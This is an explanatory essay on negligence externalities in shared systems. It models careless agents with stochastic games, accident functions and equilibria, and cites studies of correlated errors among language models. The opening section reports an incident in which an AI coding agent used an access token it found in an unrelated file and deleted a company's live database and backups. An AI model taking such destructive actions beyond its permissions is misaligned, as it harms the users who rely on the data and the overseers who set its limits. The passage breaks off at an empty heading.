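# Careless action as a negligence externality: how one agent's lapse can make a shared system unsafe

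## The basic model: careful and careless agents in one system

When several people, firms or programs depend on one system, each can usually save a little time or money by skipping a precaution, but any resulting accident hurts all of them. Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality. A negligence externality is the part of the expected harm from a careless action that falls on agents other than the one who took it. The phrase does not seem to be an established term. The theory behind it comes from accident law and economics, research on interdependent security, and the mathematics of games and learning agents.

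PocketOS, whose software runs the core operations of car-rental firms, had a small version of this problem in April 2026. Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a test copy of a live system), according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and then deleted the live database and its backups, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*. Checking which database the command would reach would have taken moments. The outage lasted 30 hours and also disrupted the company's customers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

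Only one agent acted at PocketOS. The problem becomes strategic when many agents have that kind of access and each decides for itself whether to check. A large accident may also have no single culprit. ENTSO-E (2026), the European association of grid operators, reports that an expert panel blamed the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal on many interacting factors. pv magazine describes a 440-page report that divides responsibility among the Spanish grid operator, the power plants and the regulations they worked under. A model of shared systems therefore has to allow for several lapses at once.

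### Agents, actions and states

Suppose ten coding agents, each working for a different company, write to one live database that all ten companies rely on. Before each change, an agent can either check that the command targets the right data and that a recent backup exists, or skip the check and make the change.

The careful action is to take the precaution, which requires the agent to spend c in time, computing or money. The careless action, or lapse, is to omit the precaution, whether by choice or by error. Only that agent spends c or gets the saving from omitting the precaution.

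The system is either safe or unsafe. In the safe state, the database works and everyone earns normally. An accident, here the deletion of live data, causes each agent an immediate loss L and moves the system into the unsafe state, where the database is down or half restored and everyone's work yields less until it recovers. The probability of an accident in one step is p(m), where m is the number of careless agents among the n who share the system. The shape of this accident function depends on how the system is built. The probability that one careless action causes an accident on its own is q.

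"Agent" can mean a program, a human operator or a firm, and the choice matters because the model assumes that whoever decides about c also bears L. A firm that loses its data bears L. A program bears L only to the extent that its training or instructions make the loss affect its decisions. If they don't, none of the harm, including its owner's share, affects what the program decides.

### The harm that falls on others

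Suppose each of ten agents saves 2 by skipping the check and loses 100 if there is an accident, and a single lapse causes an accident one time in a hundred. An agent that skips the check adds 1 (0.01 × 100) to its own expected loss, so it gains 1 overall. It also adds 9 to the combined expected loss of the other nine agents, and this 9 is the negligence externality, q(n − 1)L. If all ten agents skip the check for the same reason, and their lapses cause accidents independently, the chance of an accident in a step is about 9.6%. Each agent then saves 2 but expects to lose about 9.6.

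Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, apply the economic concept of an externality to learning agents. In economics, an externality is an effect of one actor on another that market transactions leave out; in *LOPT*, it is an effect that the acting agent's own reward leaves out. They measure it by comparing total welfare when every agent acts as the common optimum requires with total welfare when one agent departs from it and the others do not change their actions. In the database example, the careless agent gains 1 and causes 9 in harm that its own reward leaves out, so the measure gives 8, the net loss to the group.

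*Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (2017), which deals with large networks such as power grids, treats one agent's spending on security as a benefit to its neighbours. Agents who weigh only their own benefit will spend too little on security.

The harm can also reach people outside the group of n agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that places a bad order for supplies. The order can take revenue from a competing seller and, where the supplies matter for safety, change the risk to workers, though neither the seller nor the workers had any part in authorising the agent to buy. Likewise, a driver who cannot collect a rental car during an outage is not a player in the database game. The formula q(n − 1)L leaves such people out, so it understates the total harm wherever a system has outside users.

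### The stochastic game

A table of payoffs can describe one round of this. But an accident that changes the system also changes the payoffs in every later round, so the model needs a stochastic game, also called a Markov game. Shapley (1953) introduced the idea in *Stochastic Games*, and *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a tuple (an ordered list) of six elements, ⟨n, S, A, P, r, γ⟩, each of which has a counterpart in the database case.

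| Element | Meaning | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| n | The number of agents | Ten coding agents |
| S | The states | Safe and unsafe |
| A | The actions open to the agents | Careful or careless, for each agent |
| P | The probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | From safe to unsafe with probability p(m); from unsafe back to safe when the restoration succeeds |
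| r | Each agent's reward, given the state and everyone's actions | In the safe state, normal earnings less p(m)L, and less c for a careful agent; in the unsafe state, lower earnings |
| γ | The discount factor, at least 0 and below 1 | The weight an agent gives to the next step's earnings compared with this step's |

Most of the model's content is in the transition probabilities P. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* gives an example with two players and two states, in which the richer state follows if both players cooperate and the poorer state always follows if either defects. In the care model, a single lapse leads to the unsafe state with probability q, and most lapses have no effect.

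The discount factor γ determines how much weight an agent gives to a future unsafe state. At γ = 0, the agent considers only c and the immediate loss. As γ rises, the poor earnings during the restoration count for more. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* isolates this effect in a model with a single decision-maker. In its example, a cautious policy yields half the immediate reward of a risky one, and caution becomes the better choice once the probability of collapse passes a critical value. This value is lower for more farsighted decision-makers. Because the model has no second agent, it shows that impatience can produce carelessness without any externality. In a shared system, the externality adds to the effect of impatience.

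### Equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. It need not be a good outcome. In an example from *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), two drivers meet at a crossing and crash if both rush for the highest possible reward. Both rushing is not an equilibrium, because a driver who expects the other to rush does better by waiting. The database agents have a worse problem, because expecting the others to be careless does not make an agent careful. With the numbers above, an agent that correctly expects the other nine to skip their checks would pay 2 to reduce its own expected loss by about 0.9, so it skips its check too. Universal carelessness is therefore an equilibrium of the single round. Other costs and accident functions can give other results.

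In a stochastic game a strategy has to cover every state. With two states and two actions, each agent has four strategies that involve no randomising: careful always, careful never, careful only in the safe state, careful only in the unsafe one. To compare them an agent needs the value of being in each state, which Deng and colleagues write recursively:

V_i(s) = E[ r_i(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′) ]

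The value of a state to agent i is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, with the sum running over the possible next states s′. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each agent's strategy depends only on the current state, and no agent can raise its value in any state by changing its strategy alone. Shapley proved that such an equilibrium exists for two players with opposed interests. In the care game an accident hurts everybody, so the proof of existence relies instead on a later extension to many players by the mathematician Arlington Fink. With one state and γ = 0, the concept reduces to the ordinary Nash equilibrium, so the single round is worth studying first.

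The model assumes that past play affects agents' actions only through the current state, so agents can't punish a colleague for skipping a check if no damage resulted. This assumption seems about right for systems in which lapses leave no trace. But where agents keep logs and read each other's, it leaves out reputation and retaliation, both of which might encourage agents to be careful.

Deng and colleagues also proved that finding even an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium is, in general, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game, a problem with no known efficient method. A model with two states and identical agents can be solved by hand, but this isn't possible for large systems. There is also no reason to assume that agents in a large system will start out at an equilibrium.

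### Learning agents

Many artificial agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) describes this as a cycle in which the agent acts, receives an observation and a reward from the environment, and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions based on what it has seen) that maximises its expected total reward. With several agents, each one's reward depends on what all of them did. Independent learners ignore this dependence, and each updates on its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment.

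A learner of this sort doesn't know c, q or L beforehand. It learns only from its rewards, which include its own saving at every step but its own loss only when an accident occurs. Its rewards never include the losses of the other nine agents.

### Sabotage, over-use and error

A saboteur gains when the database disappears, while a careless agent loses L along with everyone else. This difference affects how the risk responds to protection. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) takes an earlier model of airlines deciding whether to screen baggage and adds deliberate attackers, who can seek out the airline that screens least. A careless agent isn't looking for a weak point, so stronger protection in one place does not shift its lapses to another.

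Over-use of a common resource is a more similar problem. Ng and colleagues name overfishing, pollution and traffic as classic externalities, and in these too the benefit goes to one party and the harm falls on many. But a boat that takes a tonne of fish always leaves a tonne fewer in the sea, whereas skipping a check usually does no harm until an accident happens, and then the harm comes all at once. At q = 0.01, a lone careless agent has a 37% chance of getting through a hundred steps without an accident, and if it does, it will have earned more than its careful neighbours. The two problems overlap where heavier use raises the chance of a collapse, as when too many users overload a power line.

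Error is harder to separate from chosen carelessness, because the database is equally exposed whether the agent skipped the check to save c or meant to make it and slipped. Incentives, though, affect the two differently. A charge of 10 for every skipped check will change the behaviour of an agent that saves 2 by skipping. The charge has no effect at the moment of a slip, because the agent believes it is being careful. It can only work earlier, by making it worthwhile to slow down, install a tool that blocks deletions, or give a program fewer permissions. These precautions have costs of their own, so some errors result from an earlier choice not to take them. Other errors will happen under any incentive, so m will sometimes exceed zero even when every agent has chosen care.

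*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contrasts a clerk who misreads a page and makes one bad order with a software agent that keeps making bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. Human slips are scattered, but a program's slips can repeat at every step, and treating those repeated slips as independent draws would misjudge the risk.

Real cases are sometimes hard to classify as carelessness or error. Ticong's headline attributes the PocketOS deletion to guessing instead of verifying, which sounds like a skipped check, while the OECD entry attributes it to a misinterpreted task, which sounds like an error. A charge on the agent's operator would have a good chance of preventing a skipped check but might have little effect on an error.

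### Where the ideas come from

The idea that care is costly and can be excessive comes from accident law and economics. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argued for minimizing the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, rather than the number of accidents. By that standard, a database check that costs 2 and spares ten agents an expected total loss of 10 is worth running. If the check cost 15, skipping it would be sensible.

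Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, asked whether firms, starting with airlines, have enough reason to protect themselves when their risk depends on what others do. For identical agents, they found a wide range of costs and risks over which, in Nash equilibrium, either everyone invests in protection or no one does. The model's changing state comes from the line of work that Shapley began. According to *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026), that work has focused more on cooperation and competition than on agents with separate tasks who only need to coordinate.

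Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, come close to joining these parts. They model actors who must act together to avert a climate catastrophe, and they vary how fast the system collapses and recovers, how bad the collapse is and how many actors there are. They also studied the same game with reinforcement learners, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020). Their subject falls between over-use and carelessness, because each actor draws on a common resource and the harm comes as a risk of collapse.

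## How separate choices combine into accident risk

In the database example, every skipped check brings its own 1% chance of an accident, so ten skipped checks are nearly ten times as dangerous as one. Risk combines differently in many other systems. One gap in a levee lets in the whole flood, and a second gap hardly matters. If ten companies each keep a full copy of the same data, nine of them can neglect their copies and the data will still survive. The accident function p(m) represents these differences. A single lapse can cause an accident unless p(1) is zero, in which case the other agents' care prevents it.

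### Five accident functions

The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew the main distinctions in a 1983 paper on public goods, which benefit everyone in a group no matter who pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that members' contributions add up. Hirshleifer described two other cases: weakest link, in which the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, and best shot, in which the largest does. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells the main example, a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke, and the sea comes in over the lowest one and floods the whole island.

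In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the classification to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. In Varian's illustration, a city's safety may depend on the total strength of its wall, to which every builder adds, or on the height of the wall's lowest point. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest one matters. Varian then asked how much effort self-interested builders would supply in each case.

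In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang wrote the three cases as formulas for any number of agents, where a network's protection is the average, minimum or maximum of their efforts. Effort in their model can be any value from 0 to 1, but in the care model it is 1 for a careful agent and 0 for a careless one. The minimum then drops to 0 at the first lapse, the maximum stays at 1 until all n agents are careless, and the average falls by 1/n with each lapse. This gives the weakest-link, best-shot and proportional functions in the table below, which also includes independent lapses and thresholds.

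The percentages assume ten agents and q = 1%, except in threshold and best-shot systems, where q is zero because a lone lapse cannot cause an accident. For those systems, h is the probability of an accident once enough agents are careless. The table uses h = 1% and a threshold T of 5.

| Accident function | p(m) | 1 careless | 5 careless | 10 careless | A system it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
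| Weakest link | q if m ≥ 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | A levee |
| Independent lapses | 1 − (1 − q)^m | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | A computer network open to intruders |
| Proportional risk | qm | 1% | 5% | 10% | Requests shared out among servers |
| Threshold | h if m ≥ T, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% | Majority voting |
| Best shot | h if m = n, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% | Alternative routes between two points |

### When one lapse can suffice

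In a weakest-link system, the danger is a single outside event, such as a flood, that occurs with probability q and gets through if there is any gap. Grossklags and colleagues describe the perimeter of an organisation's network as a modern levee, since one weak password can be enough to let an attacker in. Once one agent is careless, the others' lapses add nothing to the risk, so persuading nine out of ten careless agents to reform leaves it unchanged.

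If each of m independent lapses has probability q of causing harm, the system gets through a step safely with probability (1 − q)^m. Kunreuther and Heal use this function for computer networks in which an intruder who reaches one machine can reach them all, and they assume that several failures do no more damage than one. A protected machine among n − 1 unprotected ones then has a probability of 1 − (1 − q)^(n − 1) of being reached through one of the others, and this approaches 1 as the network grows. The function matches the weakest-link function only while a single agent is careless, although people often call such networks weakest-link systems.

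Proportional risk is exact when one danger strikes one agent at random. Suppose a service sends each request to one of ten servers, m of which are careless, and one request in ten is dangerous. The chance that a given request is dangerous and lands on a careless server is 0.1 × m/10, which rises by one percentage point with each lapse. Grossklags and colleagues give the example of a file transfer that many machines carry out in parallel, where the speed depends on their combined effort. The harm is a gradual slowdown, so the example fits an accident model only loosely. Agents may also differ in how much their care counts. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) studies weighted sums of effort, which would suit a database where one agent can delete everything and another can only edit a single table.

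Chains of AI agents can also fail through one lapse. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an error in a single-agent system stays isolated, but in a team the next agent may accept a faulty output as valid input and pass it on. If nobody further down the chain checks for errors, each added agent is another place where an accident can start.

### When it takes several

A best-shot system fails only if everyone is careless. Grossklags and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to cut communication between two well-connected points on the internet's backbone has to shut down every route between them. A threshold system fails if at least T of its n agents are careless, so it is a weakest-link system when T = 1 and a best-shot system when T = n.

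Voting is the usual way to build a threshold into software. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested it on a program that extracts hazard statements from official web pages about chemicals. Three different language models read the same page, and the program kept each statement that a majority reported. Each model processed nine substances ten times. On substances with several hazard statements, the weakest model failed in 30 of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69, the best in none of 70, and the vote in one of 70. Voting thus protected well against the weakest model's errors, but the team had no evidence that it beat using the best model alone. Nine substances are too few to settle the comparison.

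The vote also needs a program to count it. If that program fails with probability v, and at least two of the three models fail with probability Φ, the whole system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)Φ

Adding models cannot bring this below v. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a vote counter failing 5% of the time would remove most of the system's advantage over the middle model. Adding models also cannot correct an error that every model receives from an earlier stage. A system that tolerates a lapse by any one voter can therefore still have single points of failure before and after the vote.

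### How rare lapses add up

Suppose each agent independently has a 1% chance of lapsing at each step. A lapse might be a slip, or a random action that a reinforcement learner is trying out. The probability that at least one of n agents lapses is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is 9.6% for ten agents and 63% for a hundred. To keep this probability at 9.6% with a hundred agents, each would have to lapse about ten times less often.

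If ten agents each act carefully in 99% of their choices, then over 100 steps they make 1,000 separate choices and lapse ten times on average. The chance that none of them lapses is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If every lapse causes an accident, an accident is almost certain even though each agent rarely lapses.

However, most lapses in the database example are harmless. With q at 1%, the chance of at least one accident over the 100 steps is about 9.5% for independent lapses and for proportional risk, and 9.1% for a weakest-link system. These results are close because two agents rarely lapse in the same step. When all ten agents are always careless, the chance of an accident over 100 steps is 63% in the weakest-link system but over 99.99% with independent lapses.

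Redundancy makes rare lapses far less dangerous. If three voters each fail independently 1% of the time, at least two of them fail together in about 0.03% of steps. At the same independent failure rate, all ten members of a best-shot system would fail together once in 10^20 steps. That estimate is not credible, because something the members have in common will fail long before then.

### Lapses that come together

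If the ten agents always lapse at the same moment, each is still careless 1% of the time, but the system is exposed in only 1% of steps instead of 9.6%. In those steps, all ten agents have failed at once, so none can cover for another.

Whether lapsing together raises or lowers the risk depends on the accident function. With q at 1%, it cuts a weakest-link system's risk per step from about 0.1% to 0.01%, because nine of the ten simultaneous lapses add no further risk. It makes no difference under proportional risk, and it lowers the risk only slightly when each lapse can independently cause an accident. In a best-shot system with h at 1%, it raises the risk from practically nothing to 0.01%, the same as in the weakest-link system, because ten agents who lapse together provide no more protection than one.

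Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) prove in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* that shared errors reduce expected harm if each further error does less damage than the one before, and increase it if each does more. In their smallest example, two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time. If either error is enough to cause a loss, losses occur 36% of the time when errors are independent and 20% when they are fully shared. If a loss requires both errors, sharing raises its frequency from 4% to 20%. A threshold function meets neither condition, because harm jumps at T and is flat on both sides. When lapses are as rare as 1%, though, agents that lapse together are much more likely to reach the threshold than agents that lapse independently.

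Copies of one model are an obvious case, since they have the same training and often receive the same prompt. Beaumaster and Schrater measured how often such copies err together in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend on each other's hints. Several models read the opening rounds of 250 games and judged which of two hinting conventions each player was following. Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged 11% of the players for whom it had evidence. Three independent judges with that error rate would all be wrong about the same player 0.15% of the time, but three copies of Opus were all wrong 9% of the time. By the researchers' measure, the three copies were equivalent to 1.11 independent judges. GPT-5.4-mini had a higher error rate, 32%, but three copies of it were equivalent to 1.64 independent judges. Greater accuracy had mostly removed the scattered errors and left the shared ones. Giving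 Opus much more time to reason didn't help.

These were misjudgements rather than skipped precautions, so the figures don't apply directly to careless actions. But an agent that skips a check because it has misread the situation has also made a misjudgement, and its copies are likely to make the same one.

Mixing models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of that correlation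 would appear among any competent forecasters, because an unexpected outcome surprises them all.

The choice of models still matters. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected groups of five models whose responses to unrelated prompts differed most in structure. Under majority voting, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. In Hanabi, four different Claude models were less accurate individually than copies of Opus, but they misjudged the same player together less often (7.5% of the time for three observers, against 9%). Both gains are small compared with what full independence would bring.

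### Telling which function a system has

If an accident can happen when one agent is careless and the other n − 1 are careful, the system has no effective redundancy against that lapse. The effect of a second lapse depends on the system. In a computer network, it can open another route to an accident, while in a flood barrier it may only open another gap for the same flood.

The risk also depends on how far the harm travels. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a fire in an apartment building usually reaches only nearby floors, so m should count only the careless neighbours, not everyone in the building. Agents may also be able to isolate themselves. Brooks notes that an inhabitant of Anarchia is free to build a dyke around all of their own land. On a square island with two owners, this means protecting three sides instead of two, but the neighbour's low dyke no longer puts them at risk. A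 company can protect itself in a similar way by keeping its own copy of the shared database.

Redundancy protects a system from one lapse only if no single action, credential or shared misunderstanding can defeat all of it. Backups need particular scrutiny because the same lapse can destroy them along with the original data. At PocketOS, one agent deleted both a database and its backups.

Accident records won't always reveal the function. With ten agents that each lapse 1% of the time, two or more lapse together in only 0.4% of steps, so even a long record contains little evidence about p(5) or p(10). Deliberate tests are more informative. Beaumaster and Schrater replay games with one false belief inserted, then with two, and compare the damage. An operator could do the same in a test copy of the database by making one agent skip its check, then two. If two lapses are more than twice as dangerous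 as one, the agents have been covering for each other. Tests of pairs will still miss a threshold of three or more.

A precaution can be useless or harmful if it is based on a mistake about how agents' efforts combine. Someone who wrongly assumes that efforts add up may bring in more agents to make a weakest-link system safer. Varian found that adding agents makes a system more reliable when efforts add up, but less reliable when safety depends on the least careful agent, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very burdensome. In a weakest-link system, it is better to give fewer agents the power to cause the accident.

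Requiring every agent to take a precaution wastes money when one agent's precaution is enough. If the system needs only one intact copy of the data and each copy costs 2, requiring all ten agents to make one costs 20 for protection that 2 or 4 might buy. The danger in such a system is that everyone leaves the job to someone else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that confirmed the prediction that people free-ride most when the highest contribution determines the outcome (best shot) and least when the lowest does (weakest link). Naming one or two agents to make the copies is therefore more sensible than requiring all of them to do it.

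The choice between identical and varied agents also depends on the accident function. If an error does harm only when three reviewers all miss it, the reviewers should be as different from each other as possible. Variety has no such benefit when any one of ten agents can delete the database alone. If each agent still lapses on 1% of steps, replacing copies that lapse together with models that lapse separately raises the share of exposed steps from 1% to as much as 9.6%.

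## When being careful is an equilibrium

When a lapse has only a 1% chance of destroying the shared database, no agent has a selfish reason to give up 2 for a check. Checking is more likely to be worthwhile for an agent when each lapse is more dangerous. Suppose the ten agents are now restructuring the database, and an unchecked command destroys the live data one time in five. An agent may then want to check for its own sake, depending on what it expects the other nine to do. In a single round, all ten choose at the same time and ignore any losses that depend on future play.

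### What a precaution is worth

Suppose k of the other agents are careless and lapses are independent. One more lapse lowers the chance of a safe round from (1 − q)^k to (1 − q)^(k + 1), a difference of q(1 − q)^k, so taking care is in the agent's own interest if

c ≤ q(1 − q)^k L

An accident costs each of the n agents L, so the group gains from the same precaution if

c ≤ nq(1 − q)^k L

The gap between the two limits, (n − 1)q(1 − q)^k L, is the negligence externality. When c lies between the limits, the agent skips a precaution that would make the group better off overall. With ten agents, q = 0.2 and L = 100, the values are as follows.

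| Careless agents among the other nine | Value of a check to the agent | Value to all ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 102 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 82 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 27 |

Suppose a check costs 10. If the other nine are careful, the agent can pay 10 to avoid an expected loss of 20, so universal care is an equilibrium, and it costs each agent 10. If the other nine are careless, checking reduces the agent's expected loss by only 2.7, because the others will probably destroy the data anyway. So universal carelessness is also an equilibrium, and each agent's expected loss is 89.3. All ten would prefer to be careful together, but an agent that starts checking alone loses money.

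There is no equilibrium in which some of these agents are definitely careful and the rest definitely careless. In any such mixture, a careful agent has one more careless colleague than a careless agent does, so checking is worth less to the careful agent. If checking is worth 10 to the careful agents, it is worth more than 10 to the careless ones, so they should switch to being careful.

If an agent can't observe the other nine but expects each to be careless independently with probability x, a check is worth qL(1 − qx)^9 on average. This equals 10 when x is about 37%, which is the tipping point. Ten agents that each expect 30% carelessness will all make their checks, while ten that each expect 45% will all skip them, even though the database, costs and risks are the same. If every agent is careless at the tipping-point rate, none gains by changing, but this third equilibrium is unstable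 because a slight rise in expected carelessness makes lapsing better for everyone.

When a check costs 25, universal care is no longer an equilibrium, because a check is worth at most 20 to the agent that makes it. The agents would still be better off if they were all careful, since each would bear a cost of 25 instead of an expected 89.3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

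With these numbers, care is the only equilibrium when a check costs less than 2.7, and carelessness is the only equilibrium when it costs more than 20. In between, both are equilibria. The group is better off with universal care than with universal carelessness at any cost up to 89.3. At a cost of 10, the agents could agree to check, and none would want to break the agreement if they believed the others would keep it. At a cost of 25, each would want to break it even then, so c or L has to change, for example through a charge for lapses.

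### How redundancy gets used up

For any accident function, a precaution is worth [p(k + 1) − p(k)]L to the agent that takes it. Independent lapses have a concave accident function, meaning that each further lapse adds less risk than the one before. Care is then a strategic complement, so it is worth more to an agent when more of the others take care. Weakest-link systems are the extreme case, where a check is worth qL if everyone else is careful and nothing if even one other agent is careless. Under proportional risk, a check is always worth qL, so there is no tipping point and an agent doesn't need to guess what the others will do.

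In a threshold system, a precaution is worth hL when exactly T − 1 others are careless, and nothing otherwise. Suppose there are ten agents, with T = 5, h = 20%, L = 100 and a precaution cost of 10. If all ten start out careful, up to four can stop, each saving 10 without creating any risk. A fifth would lose by stopping, because its lapse would expose everyone to a 20% chance of an accident and cost it an expected 20. Having exactly four careless agents is therefore an equilibrium, and it uses up all four lapses the system was designed to survive before anything has gone wrong.

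If nobody ever slips, this outcome is good, because there are no accidents and the group runs six checks instead of ten. But suppose each of the six careful agents slips 1% of the time. A single slip brings the number of careless agents to five, which happens in 5.9% of rounds. If all ten were trying to be careful, five would have to slip together, which happens about once in 41 million rounds. A seventh careful agent would reduce the group's expected loss from 11.7 to 0.4, which is worth more than its cost of 10. But that agent would get only a tenth of the benefit, about 1.1, so it stays careless. Agents left to themselves will therefore keep no redundancy, even where one more careful agent would save the group more than it costs.

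The agents also have to settle which four may lapse, and nothing in the game favours any of the 210 possible choices over another. If all ten lapse with the same probability, they can't reach this equilibrium reliably. The chance that exactly four of the other nine are careless is never above 26%, so a check adds at most 5.2 to an agent's expected payoff and subtracts 10. The only equilibrium in which all ten lapse with the same probability is therefore the one where every agent is careless. Identical copies of one program, choosing independently and without assigned roles, would face this problem.

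In a best-shot system, the equilibrium has one careful agent and no reserve at all.

### Agents with unequal stakes

The agents so far have been identical. Varian studied two agents who can differ in how much they value a working system and in what a unit of effort costs them. Each can choose any amount of effort, and the ratio of value to unit cost determines how much effort each would make alone.

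Suppose that reliability is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the total, lowest or highest effort, depending on the system. A large company values a working system at 1,000 and pays 100 per unit of effort, so its ratio of value to cost is 10. A small company values it at 100 and pays 20, a ratio of 5. Acting alone, the large company would aim for 90% reliability and the small one for 80%. Varian's conditions then give these results.

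| How efforts combine | Who works in equilibrium | Reliability in equilibrium | Reliability that is best for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The large company alone | 90% | 98% |
| Weakest link | Both, equally | Anything up to 80% | 89% |
| Best shot | One company alone | 90% or 80% | 98% |

When reliability depends on total effort, the small company does nothing, because the large one already provides more reliability than the small one would pay for. This is inefficient, because the small company could do the same work at a fifth of the cost. Varian found that this happens whenever the agent with the higher ratio also has the higher unit cost.

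In a weakest-link system, neither agent gains by doing more than the other. Any common level of effort is therefore an equilibrium, up to the level preferred by the agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, here the small company. When the agents are identical, the best of these equilibria is also the best outcome for the group, however many agents there are. Safety requires a precaution from everyone, so each agent weighs the cost of one precaution against one share of the benefit, and the group faces the same trade-off for each member. The danger is that the agents settle on a worse equilibrium.

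Varian treats best shot like total effort, with the higher-ratio agent doing all the work. But this example has a second equilibrium, in which the small company works alone and reliability is 80%. The large company would like 90%, but it can't get there by adding to the small company's effort, because only the highest effort counts. It would have to pay 230 to provide the whole 90% itself, and would gain only 100. So in best-shot systems, the agent with the most at stake may leave the work to a less motivated one.

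The order of moves also matters. If the large company goes first in the total-effort case, it does nothing, knowing that the small company will provide 80%. Varian proves that when efforts add up, moving in sequence never raises reliability and may lower it. He recommends having the agent with the lower ratio go first. In a weakest-link system, moving in sequence helps because the first agent can choose the highest level that the second is willing to match, which eliminates the worse equilibria.

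### The airline baggage model

Kunreuther and Heal developed the one-round model for airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline. They cite the 1988 bombing of Pan Am 103 over Lockerbie. The bomb travelled from Malta through Frankfurt to London, where it was loaded onto the plane, and neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow inspected the transferred bag.

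Call the probability that an unscreened bag destroys the airline's own plane d, and the probability that it destroys another airline's plane t. (Kunreuther and Heal write p and q.) In their two-airline example, d is 0.2, t is 0.1, a loss costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. These are one airline's expected costs:

| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 185 | 285 |
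| It does not screen | 200 | 280 |

Screening saves an airline 15 if the other airline screens, but loses it 5 if the other doesn't, because it pays the full 185 and may still lose the plane to a transferred bag. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both airlines screen and one where neither does. Both exist whenever screening costs between dL(1 − t) and dL, which here is between 180 and 200. With ten airlines the range is almost the same, from 180.9 to 200.

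In a computer network, the range is much wider because a virus can damage every machine it reaches, whereas a bomb can destroy only one plane and is less likely to reach any given airline as the number of airlines grows. With the same probabilities and ten computers, protection is worth 200 to an owner if everyone else has it and only 77 if nobody else does. As the network grows, the second figure approaches zero. The care condition for the shared database simplifies this network case by assuming that a lapse is as likely to harm its author as anyone else, so a single probability q replaces d and t.

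Both models assume that a precaution does nothing against other agents' failures. *Interdependent Defense Games* relaxes this by adding a probability α that a danger arriving from elsewhere still gets through to an agent that has invested in protection. If r is the probability that the others cause an accident, protection in the database example is worth

[q + (1 − q − α)r]L

When α is 1, this is the original care condition. When α is below 1 − q, protection becomes more valuable as others become more careless, so it substitutes for their care. If q is 0.2, this happens when protection stops more than a fifth of the danger from others.

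Even weaker protection can remove the bad equilibrium. Suppose the precaution includes a partial private backup that spares the agent a tenth of the harm from other agents' lapses. When all nine others are careless, the precaution is then worth 11.3 to the agent instead of 2.7. Since it costs 10, the agent would take it, and universal carelessness is no longer an equilibrium. So the tipping result depends on the rather strict assumption that the precaution gives an agent little or no protection from others' lapses, and giving each agent some protection may be easier than changing what ten agents expect of each other.

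When protection is complete (α = 0), agents free-ride. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) finds a single equilibrium in this case, because each agent that protects itself reduces the danger to the others. Kunreuther and Heal note that vaccination works this way, since there is little point in getting vaccinated if everyone else already has been.

Suppose each company can leave the shared database and run its own copy for 50, after which it neither causes nor suffers accidents there. Companies will leave until three remain, since sharing with two careless others costs an expected 48.8, slightly less than a private copy. The group does best if nine leave.

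### Tipping a careless group

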